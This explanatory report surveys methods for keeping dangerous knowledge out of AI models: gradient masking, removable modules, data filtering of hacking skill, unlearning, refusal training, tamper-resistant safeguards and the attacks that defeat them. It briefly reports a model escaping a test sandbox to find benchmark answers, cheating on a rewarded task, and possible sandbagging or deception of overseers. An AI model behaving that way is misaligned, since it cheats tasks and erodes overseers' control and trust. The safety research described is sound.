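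In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They gave each article a single label from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so an article labelled as medicine could contain unlabelled biology. They compared masking against two filters, a narrow one that removed biology articles and a broad one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

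The table expresses the loss of skill as a percentage of computing. A figure of 38% means a model trained on everything would have needed 38% less computing to match the restricted model's skill. A negative figure means the restricted model did better.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
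| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than the broad filter and did much less damage to knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. It also caused a 5% loss in general knowledge, whereas the filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the same computing on more general text. The original form of gradient routing performed far worse, finishing training at about the level the narrowly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through.

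Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge came back. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's internal handling of a subject, recovered the knowledge fully in 50 steps. The masked model took 350 steps, seven times as many, and about 92 million tokens of biology. Masking was about as durable as filtering, since the broadly filtered model also took 350 steps and the narrowly filtered one took 325. Among models with equal general knowledge, the masked model at first relearned biology faster than the narrowly filtered one. The researchers suspect that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

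The version for trusted users, which kept the reserved weights, was still poor at biology, with a loss of 85% on the same scale. A vetted biologist would have gained little from it. Looser masking cut that loss to 30%, but deleting the reserved weights then removed less, 88% instead of 99%.

### GRAM and its four removable modules

In July 2026 the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a method meant to make both versions useful. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code.

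When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module. The module always learns from this text, while in the main experiment the general weights learned from it only about half the time. On general text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the general weights work well with or without one.

Roland and colleagues score each model by how much of its training an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to reach the same skill. A model that scores 1.0 matches the finished ordinary model, and one that scores 0.5 matches it halfway through training. On children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM with a topic's module deleted scored 0.77 on that topic, and models trained without that topic scored 0.78. Both figures are high because most of any story is ordinary language. The effect of deleting a module is easier to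 see in the stories themselves. Given an opening in which someone hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model with its aliens module wrote about a small glowing alien. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

The stories also show why the general weights should learn from some of the restricted text. Freezing those weights whenever the model trained on restricted text brought the score on removed topics down to 0.69, but general performance was only 0.90. Never freezing them raised general performance to 0.97 and the score on removed topics to 0.89.

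The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, one trained on general text alone and four that each added one subject. A single GRAM model roughly matched all five with a fifth of the training compute. It also worked with all four modules switched on at once, although it had never been trained that way.

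GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers hid half of the labels at random. The score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filtered model had learned from all the unlabelled text. This is the best evidence that routing helps with labelling errors, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusually worded passages. Absorption may work less well on these if the reserved weights were never trained on anything similar. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

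They repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using virology as the permitted subject. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects as size increased. This widening gap is encouraging, but in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

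GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method called MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test was mild because the imagined attacker had only about half a million tokens on each subject, compared with the roughly 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. The attacker's data also stayed the same size as the models grew, so it became smaller relative to what they had learned, which may explain part of the apparent gain in resistance at larger sizes. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

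A simpler method is to train one model on filtered data, then train a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each restricted subject. This matched GRAM in the main comparison, but it did worse when several add-ons were active together and was no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing. GRAM's advantage therefore depends on how many subjects a developer wants to combine and how incomplete the labels are.

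The work is preliminary. Anthropic's plain-language account, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. That was still its position in October 2026. Roland and colleagues warn that GRAM could add a lot of complexity to a production system. They tested models only straight after pretraining, so they also don't know how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant without blurring the separation.

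GRAM also has to start at the beginning of pretraining, so it cannot help with models that already exist. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. REX adds new experts to a finished model, trains it so that dangerous knowledge collects in them and fades elsewhere, then cuts them out and applies a light round of unlearning to the rest. In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a test of weapons-related biology, from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Cutting out the experts changed the score on general academic knowledge by less than three points.

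Routing can apply to behaviour as well as knowledge, which makes it relevant to misalignment. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed a model's cheating on a rewarded task into removable weights. Deleting those weights almost eliminated the cheating.

### Separation in training, choice at deployment

Removable modules restrict AI both during training and at deployment. The separation has to happen during training, because nobody can cleanly cut virology out of a model once it is mixed with the model's other knowledge. REX still requires a further round of training to separate the two. The operator then decides at deployment who gets the knowledge, and can decide differently for each user. In Nardo's examples, a pharmaceutical researcher gets chemistry and biology, a security analyst gets cybersecurity, and a schoolteacher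 gets basic science without its dangerous applications.

For a closed-weight model, putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module would make an access rule harder to get around. If a virology module is switched off, a jailbreak can reach only what the general weights contain. The operator still has to decide whom to trust, which is the job of trusted access programmes, and a vetted user given access to the module could still misuse it. Anyone who stole the complete weights would get every module.

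A developer of open-weight models can delete the modules before publication and keep the full version for vetted users. The published model then has the same protection that filtering would give it. But everyone who downloads it gets the same configuration, so most of the flexibility is lost.

The method could also help developers control a model by withholding knowledge from it, though this remains a proposal. Nardo suggests separate modules for what a model knows about its own training, the tests it faces and the systems that monitor it. Developers could then switch off its knowledge of the tests and see whether its behaviour changes, which might reveal that it had been underperforming on purpose.

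### Could a model work out the missing knowledge?

A common objection is that removing knowledge works only on a model that stops learning. A capable model could read the missing material, learn it over time or deduce it from its remaining knowledge.

The easiest way for a model to get the missing knowledge is to read it. Models trained on filtered data can already use documents in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with masking. They therefore present their method as one layer of defence in depth.

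Continual learning could restore removed knowledge, because a model that kept updating its weights after release would be fine-tuning itself. In the retraining experiments, removed knowledge returned when the model was trained on enough suitable text. The masked Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover fully, which is a lot for a person to collect by hand but little for a system that reads the internet all day.

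An operator could respond by routing the new learning into removable experts too. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who gave their model another 250 million tokens of ordinary training with the removable experts attached, then cut the experts out again. Its score on weapons-related biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, whereas a model treated with the best unlearning method went from 44.1% to 78.3%. New knowledge had mostly stayed out of the part that the public would receive. This protection requires the operator to control the updates, because someone running a downloaded copy doesn't have the removed experts and has no reason to add new ones.

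Deduction is harder to prevent, because the knowledge need not come from any dangerous text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) show this on a small scale in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, giving each article its own combination of removable neurons. Switching off an article's neurons made the model forget most of the facts found only in that article. It still got some of them right, and so did a model they retrained without the article, which must have inferred them from related articles.

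Perfect removal would not have helped with those facts. But many others disappeared from both models, because nothing else in Wikipedia implied them. How easily a model can deduce restricted knowledge therefore depends on the subject. An arbitrary detail, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, is hard to deduce, while a consequence of textbook biology may not be. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon.

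These experiments probably understate the problem, because they tested how well models predict text or answer short questions, without letting them reason at length, search for information or run experiments of their own. A model that can do those things has more ways to fill gaps in its knowledge, and the models that do them best are also the ones developers most want to restrict.

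## Do skills left out of training return through general ability?

A model may not know a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. Skills are harder to leave out, because a model can often assemble them from abilities it learned for other purposes. Hacking is the clearest case so far. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still became far better at hacking than its predecessor. Dangerous work in biology depends more on rare knowledge, so removing text from the training data may be more effective there.

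### Facts, skills and stunting

A fact here means something a model can't work out from everything else it knows, such as the temperature at which a particular reaction fails. A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task, and most skills have parts. To write an exploit (a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it), someone has to read unfamiliar code, figure out how it handles unexpected input, test the idea, and try again when the test fails. Programmers do the same things when they fix ordinary bugs, so a company that wants a good coding model has to teach it nearly all the parts of exploit writing.

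Models can also learn skills without reading about them, through reinforcement learning, the rewarded practice that forms part of post-training. Developers can run this practice on a huge scale for coding because software can check automatically whether code works. Removing documents about hacking doesn't affect this practice. Developers can remove hacking exercises too, but long practice at difficult debugging probably teaches much of the same skill.

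Bostrom raised an early version of this problem when he discussed stunting, the method of limiting a system's abilities or information. He argued that a sufficiently capable system could infer information withheld from it. Even with no data about the outside world, he thought, such a system might learn a good deal by examining its own code and hardware, which reflect its makers' choices. Limiting abilities is difficult for a different reason, because loose limits risk letting the system find a way to make itself more intelligent, while limits that are too tight leave it no more useful than ordinary software.

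Bostrom had in mind a superintelligent system that might turn against its makers, which is a case of misalignment. No current model is known to deduce so much from so little. But a weaker form of the objection applies to current models, and to misuse as well, because a model can arrive at a skill left out of its training by combining things that its developers taught it on purpose.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

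Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot used much more computing power for post-training than it had for K3, and trained the new model on hundreds of kinds of tasks together.

As this training grew, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to a group of security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that usually uses more carefully chosen data. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability was a by-product of broad coding data. That seems only partly right, since someone at Moonshot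 chose to include the security tasks.

For the open release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that data, using its own test of exploit writing. The test covers recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it achieves arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target, within three attempts.

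The table combines these results with two scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), one for K3 and one for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column is the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 |
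| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 to 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 to 1 |

With the security data kept, the score rose by 57.2 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Removing the data took away 9.5 of those points:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

So removal took away about a sixth of the rise, and the other five-sixths remained.

This way of counting may understate the effect of removing the data, because differences between scores shrink near the top of a scale. The released model failed on 19% of tasks, twice as many as the version that kept the data. The odds of success rose 19-fold from K3 to the version with the data, and removing the data then cut them by a factor of 2.2. If every doubling of the odds counts as an equal gain, removal cut the gain by about 27%. Allowing three attempts also hides some of the difference, because a model that has become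 less reliable can fail twice and still get full credit. Most of the improvement survived on all of these measures.

### What the comparison leaves open

Moonshot's comparison can't show how much of the hacking skill behind the 81% came from general coding ability, because K3.1 Pro began as K3 and inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when it started partway through training, and Moonshot started filtering only after pretraining. Some of the remaining skill may therefore come from old security text in K3's pretraining, some from material that the later filter missed, and some from general ability. Separating these sources would require training a model from scratch without security material, which would be extremely expensive at this size.

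K3.1 Pro had far more practice of every kind than K3, so its 57-point gain reflects all of Moonshot's extra training. Only comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of the data, and that comparison covers one pair of models on one test that outsiders cannot run.

The test also gives the model a known flaw and a hint, so it measures only one part of an attack. It leaves out finding an unknown flaw in a large program and moving through a company's network after breaking in. It doesn't measure how quickly someone with the weights could train the missing material back in, either. That matters a good deal for an open-weight model, because public writing on computer security is plentiful and an attacker can check automatically whether an exploit works. An attacker who wants to restore hacking skill can therefore find data more easily than one who wants to restore the biology that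 O'Brien and colleagues filtered out.

### Moonshot's policy on releasing weights

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company therefore compares a new model with what people can already use. It considers K3.1 Pro acceptable because the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but it never said that it had made the model harmless.

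Removing the security data lowered the model's score on Moonshot's test by 9.5 points. That was enough to put the released version behind DeepSeek's open model, which the version with the data would have beaten.

A relative standard has two weaknesses, however. The permitted level rises whenever a closed-weight company releases a stronger model, whether or not defences have improved. The comparison is also uneven, because a downloaded model lacks the deployment controls of a closed one. An open model can therefore be somewhat less capable and still give a criminal more help.

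Moonshot argues for releasing the weights anyway because defenders need them. Open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The company also argues that such capabilities should spread gradually. Maier takes this argument seriously but points out that it depends on K3.1 Pro being behind the closed models, which Moonshot showed only with an internal test.

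### What outside testers found

In July 2026, a joint team from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed the original K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Their results are a starting point for judging the newer model.

The team used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The test gives credit for each stage on the way to a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's 32% isn't comparable to its 33.3% on Moonshot's test. Moonshot's test uses different software and counts only complete successes, and K3 had none on ExploitBench.

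The team also tested K3 on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a way through it. The team concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

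K3's weakness was therefore mostly in the hardest exploit work and in long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was strong on smaller technical tasks and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. More training on long tasks of any kind could plausibly help a model like this more than training on extra text about hacking.

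Later in the year, the UK institute AISI tested K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, and published the comparison as *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute treats Mythos 5 as the closed-weight frontier of that month, although it isn't Anthropic's most capable model. The comparison used three new ranges, and Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

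| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network with basic protections, attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| Better-protected network, attacker starts outside | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none, reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

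K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had removed the security data. The small differences between the two models mean little with so few attempts. K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to modify or jailbreak it. Each successful run cost about $42.

AISI tested only the released model, so we can't tell from its results how much better the other version would have done. It also didn't test exploit writing, the ability Moonshot measured. Moonshot's removal may have weakened that ability more than it weakened attacks on networks, which depend heavily on planning, using ordinary tools and recovering from mistakes. Any customer would want those skills in an agent for office work or programming.

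The same skills matter for misalignment. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test sandbox and looked online for the answers to a benchmark it was meant to solve itself. A model that is good at getting around obstacles can use that skill to evade its own restrictions or to help a criminal, and a developer can't remove the skill without making the model worse at ordinary work.

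### Anthropic's attempts with Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Anthropic has also tried to hold back hacking ability during training, in models whose weights it does not release. *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of a model released in April 2026, says the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber capabilities while keeping others. The announcement reports that Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group.

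This doesn't show how well the experiment worked. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so it would probably have been worse at hacking even without the training. The announcement gives no figure for the effect and no comparison with a version that didn't receive the training, so Moonshot's disclosure is more informative, despite its limits. In addition to the training, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply for verified access.

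Opus 5, from July 2026, offers stronger evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes gains over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in coding and long professional tasks. The model's general ability is close to that of Anthropic's strongest models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Claude Opus 5*, says it matches or beats Mythos 5 on some tests. But it is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

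Opus 5 finds software flaws about as well as Mythos but turns far fewer of them into working exploits. On a test with the Firefox browser, its full success rate was about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos.

This counts against the simplest version of the claim, in which general ability alone brings skills back. If that were true, a model close to Mythos on most tasks would also have been close at writing exploits. Finding a flaw may mostly require reading code carefully, which every good coding model learns to do, but turning the flaw into an exploit may need more specialised practice. If so, a developer can leave that practice out of training.

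Opus 5 still improved on its predecessor at exploiting flaws, so avoiding the training slowed the skill's growth but didn't stop it. It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the training. Opus 5 is faster than Fable 5 and half the price, which suggests a smaller model, and Mowshowitz thinks the largest models have some general advantage that most tasks don't require. Exploit writing could be a task that requires it. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish scores for two models that differ only in whether they received the relevant training, as Moonshot did.

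### Which dangerous abilities depend on rare knowledge?

Removing an ability from training is less likely to work if a model could acquire it elsewhere. Hacking is close to the worst case. It shares most of its skills with programming, which is among the most valuable things a model can do. Practice takes few resources, and a computer can mark the results. Even the specialised facts are easy to find, since companies publish descriptions of flaws so that users know to install the fixes.

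Weapons are different because a text model can't practise making them. It gets no automatic signal that a culture has died or a compound is impure, so it has to rely on what people have written. Much of the important detail is also arbitrary, such as which strain of a microbe grew well in a particular laboratory, and can't be worked out through general intelligence. Some details of nuclear weapons are state secrets that should never have been in the training data, and a would-be builder's main obstacle is getting the material. The filtering results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that biology partly fits this description.

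But some biological tasks depend on general ability too. Anthropic has found that its models could predict properties of viral shells, the protein coats around viruses' genetic material, without being trained for that task. Gene therapy researchers redesign the shells of harmless viruses to carry treatments into chosen cells, so predicting how a change will affect a shell is medically useful. It could also help someone alter a dangerous virus.

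The finding matters for restriction at source because the model had no special training for the task that a developer could have left out. If the ability came from general biology and general reasoning, a filter would have to remove much of one or the other to prevent it. However, a model that was never trained to do a task may still have been trained on papers about it, and a filter could remove those. Predicting a property is also far easier than making a working virus, which takes equipment, materials and hands-on skill. The finding shows that one step in biological design doesn't need special training, but not how many other steps are like it.

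Any large project also involves general work, such as ordering supplies and deciding what to try after a failure. A model trained without any papers on dangerous viruses could still help with that work just as well. Filtering therefore works best when the missing facts are the main obstacle and the user has no other source for them.

Some of the abilities that matter most in misalignment depend on hardly any rare facts that a developer could withhold. Deceiving an overseer requires understanding what other people know and believe, which a model needs for almost any conversation. Sabotaging research requires knowing how to do the research. A developer can still withhold particular information, such as how its monitoring works, and a system may have trouble guessing the details. Bostrom objects that withholding information becomes less reliable as the system gets better at inference.

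### Is a delay worth having?

A restriction that eventually fails can still be useful if it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, however capable their models are. The UK institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. It makes the related point that this gap provides advance notice of what anyone will soon be able to do without a developer's safeguards.

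By a rough calculation, Moonshot's removal might have delayed the rise in hacking ability by two to four weeks. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July and K3.1 Pro about 14 weeks later. If hacking ability had risen evenly over that period, a sixth of the rise would equal a little over two weeks of progress. Using the odds instead, the 27% reduction would equal nearly four weeks. Progress is uneven, and the test may not represent real attacks, so these figures suggest only that the delay was weeks rather than years. An attacker could also have used DeepSeek's model, which did better than the released K3.1 Pro on the same test. For that attacker, the removal lowered the best available score only from 90.5% to 85.7%.

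A few weeks is enough time to install an urgent patch, but not to replace an old hospital system. A longer delay would need earlier and more thorough removal, and other open-weight developers would have to do the same. Moonshot's own argument for open weights also suggests that removal would hurt defenders, who look for flaws with the same skills that attackers use. A model that is worse at exploiting a flaw is also worse at showing a company that the flaw is serious. Exempting a verified security team from request filters wouldn't give it a skill that the model never learned.

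The AISI tests give some evidence that defenders can use extra time well, but only if they go beyond basic security. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each completed some attacks on the small company network, which followed baseline security guidance, but neither completed an attack on the well-secured network, where a security review had found no known way in. According to Faisal, the institute still recommends investing in baseline controls, as does official British advice. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed, and the institute expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027.

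## Do refusals and censorship trained into a model last?

When a subject is too useful or too widespread to leave out of the training data, a developer can still train the model not to discuss it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, while unlearning tries to remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Both change what most users get from a model, but neither has held up well against people who have the model's weights.

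Chinese political censorship is the most complete real-world example of restrictions trained into AI models. Chinese law specifies what companies' models may not say, and the companies publish the weights of many of those models, so outsiders can study how the censorship works and try to remove it.

### How refusal training works

Developers usually start refusal training by collecting requests that the model should decline and pairing each with a suitable refusal. They then train the model to predict these refusals as it would any other text, mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

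The developer then trains the model on preferences. Each example has a request and two answers, such as a refusal and a harmful reply, with a label showing which is better. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage:

gain of an answer = log(its probability now ÷ its probability in the frozen copy)

Training adjusts the weights so that the refusal gains more in likelihood than the harmful reply, with each gain measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old likelihood. If the refusal has become twice as likely and the harmful reply half as likely, the difference is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.4. Other developers train a separate model to score answers as human raters would, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly.

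Most companies keep their refusal data private, but the makers of Tulu 3, an open model, published theirs. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data covers 36 topics in ten categories. Some are dangerous, such as malicious uses, but others are only awkward, such as questions that treat the model as a person with a private life.

This training scores only the words of the model's answer, not its knowledge, so the model can do well by recognising a type of request and starting to refuse. What it learned about the subject in pretraining can remain unchanged.

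Work on censored models supports this. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes correct ones, so they must have had the knowledge. When the researchers asked a model whether its own earlier answers were true, it classified them nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did. Several techniques elicited more correct information, although none eliminated the false answers. The researchers chose questions that tended to produce false answers, so the results don't show how often the models give them in general.

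The gap between what a model says and what it knows also matters for misalignment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety training based on behaviour is not robust to failures such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The simplest kind reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on text about the forbidden subject at each step, so the model assigns that text a lower and lower probability.

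The loss has no upper limit, so a program that kept raising it could wreck the whole model. SEAM, a safeguard that includes unlearning, avoids this by minimising a different quantity:

unlearning loss = −log(loss on harmful text)

Raising the loss on harmful text from 1 to 2 lowers this quantity by 0.69, but raising it from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.10. The pressure therefore fades as the harmful text becomes less likely. The developer adds a second term to preserve behaviour the model should keep, and sets the weight of each term.

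A model that assigns low probability to a text may still have the knowledge behind it. If the knowledge were gone, the model should relearn the subject about as slowly as a model never trained on it would learn it. Models treated with unlearning usually relearn much faster, as in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, and further ordinary training can be enough to restore the knowledge.

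These methods are more useful when people can only send requests to the model. Circuit breaking, for example, worked better than filtering the training data when the prompt contained biology information, so it could help a company that keeps its weights private.

### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

By 2024, several groups had shown that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo refusal training. Researchers responded with safeguards meant to survive such fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain and test two of these safeguards, TAR and SEAM.

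During training, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures whether the altered model prefers harmful replies to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage. Another term in the training objective keeps the model's performance and internal activity on harmless text close to what they were.

SEAM is meant to make a model worse at everything else if someone trains it to be better at harmful tasks. It calculates one gradient for harmful text and another for harmless text, and trains the model to make the two point in directions as close to opposite as possible.

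Kuo and colleagues attacked both safeguards without any fine-tuning. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to one standard set of requests.

| Safeguard | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM added | 2% | 73% |
| TAR added | 5% | 26% |

The researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so the figures overstate the success rate of a single attempt. But someone with the weights can keep trying. TAR held up much better than SEAM in this test. On another set of requests, though, the TAR model gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any attack, compared with 7% for the ordinary model.

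Kuo and colleagues trace the failures to an assumption behind both designs, that an attacker would have to teach the model something harmful. Models already learn a lot of harmful material in pretraining, so the attacker may only need to get past the refusals. The researchers built an extra defence against their own attacks, but it cut the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

Claims of tamper resistance are also hard to compare, because research groups choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and variants. O'Brien and colleagues also compared earlier studies and found that their own filtered models had withstood more fine-tuning than any of those studies had tried.

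This matters only if a model refuses in the first place, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse in the UK institute's hacking tests.

### What Chinese rules ask of developers

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, as well as obscenity and false information.

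Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. It sets no numerical limit and doesn't list subjects to remove. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the output, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report the matter. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

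The numbers come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but officials can use it when they assess services for registration. Its main text requires developers to filter all training data for "illegal and unhealthy" information, covering 29 risks that range from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. An appendix, marked "for reference", sets out how to test compliance.

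| What the assessor checks | Threshold | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, sampled before and after collection | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy | Main text |
| Filtered training data, at least 4,000 items of each type, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Filtered training data, at least 10% of the total, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
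| The model's answers to test questions | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |
| Questions the model must refuse | Refuses at least 95% | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuses at most 5% | Appendix |

The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't meet it by putting a filter around a model that gives forbidden answers. This makes the threshold a restriction at source in the strict sense. The standard also includes deployment controls, such as automatic screening of users' requests, staff to monitor the service, and suspension of users who keep entering forbidden material.

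The test includes questions that a model should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and heroes. A model that refused every sensitive question would fail this part of the test, so developers have a reason to teach models approved answers as well as refusals.

The data thresholds are too loose to keep a subject out of a model. If forbidden material made up 2% of a trillion training tokens, the model would still train on 20 billion tokens of it, 40 times what remained in the earlier example of a filter with 95% recall. Filtering at this level could shift what a model tends to say, but the model would still learn about the subject.

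Companies may not meet even these thresholds. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far they will follow such rules while they rush to develop new models. But regulators do intervene. Pan and Xu's 2026 paper, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quotes the official account of an enforcement campaign the year before. According to that account, the developer Baichuan acted at source by no longer using questionable data sources, while another company, 360, acted in deployment by improving the system that blocks sensitive content.

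### How Chinese models respond to political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

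The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are simply weaker or more cautious. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals also predated the Interim Measures. Both findings fit the view that regulation caused the censorship, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it.

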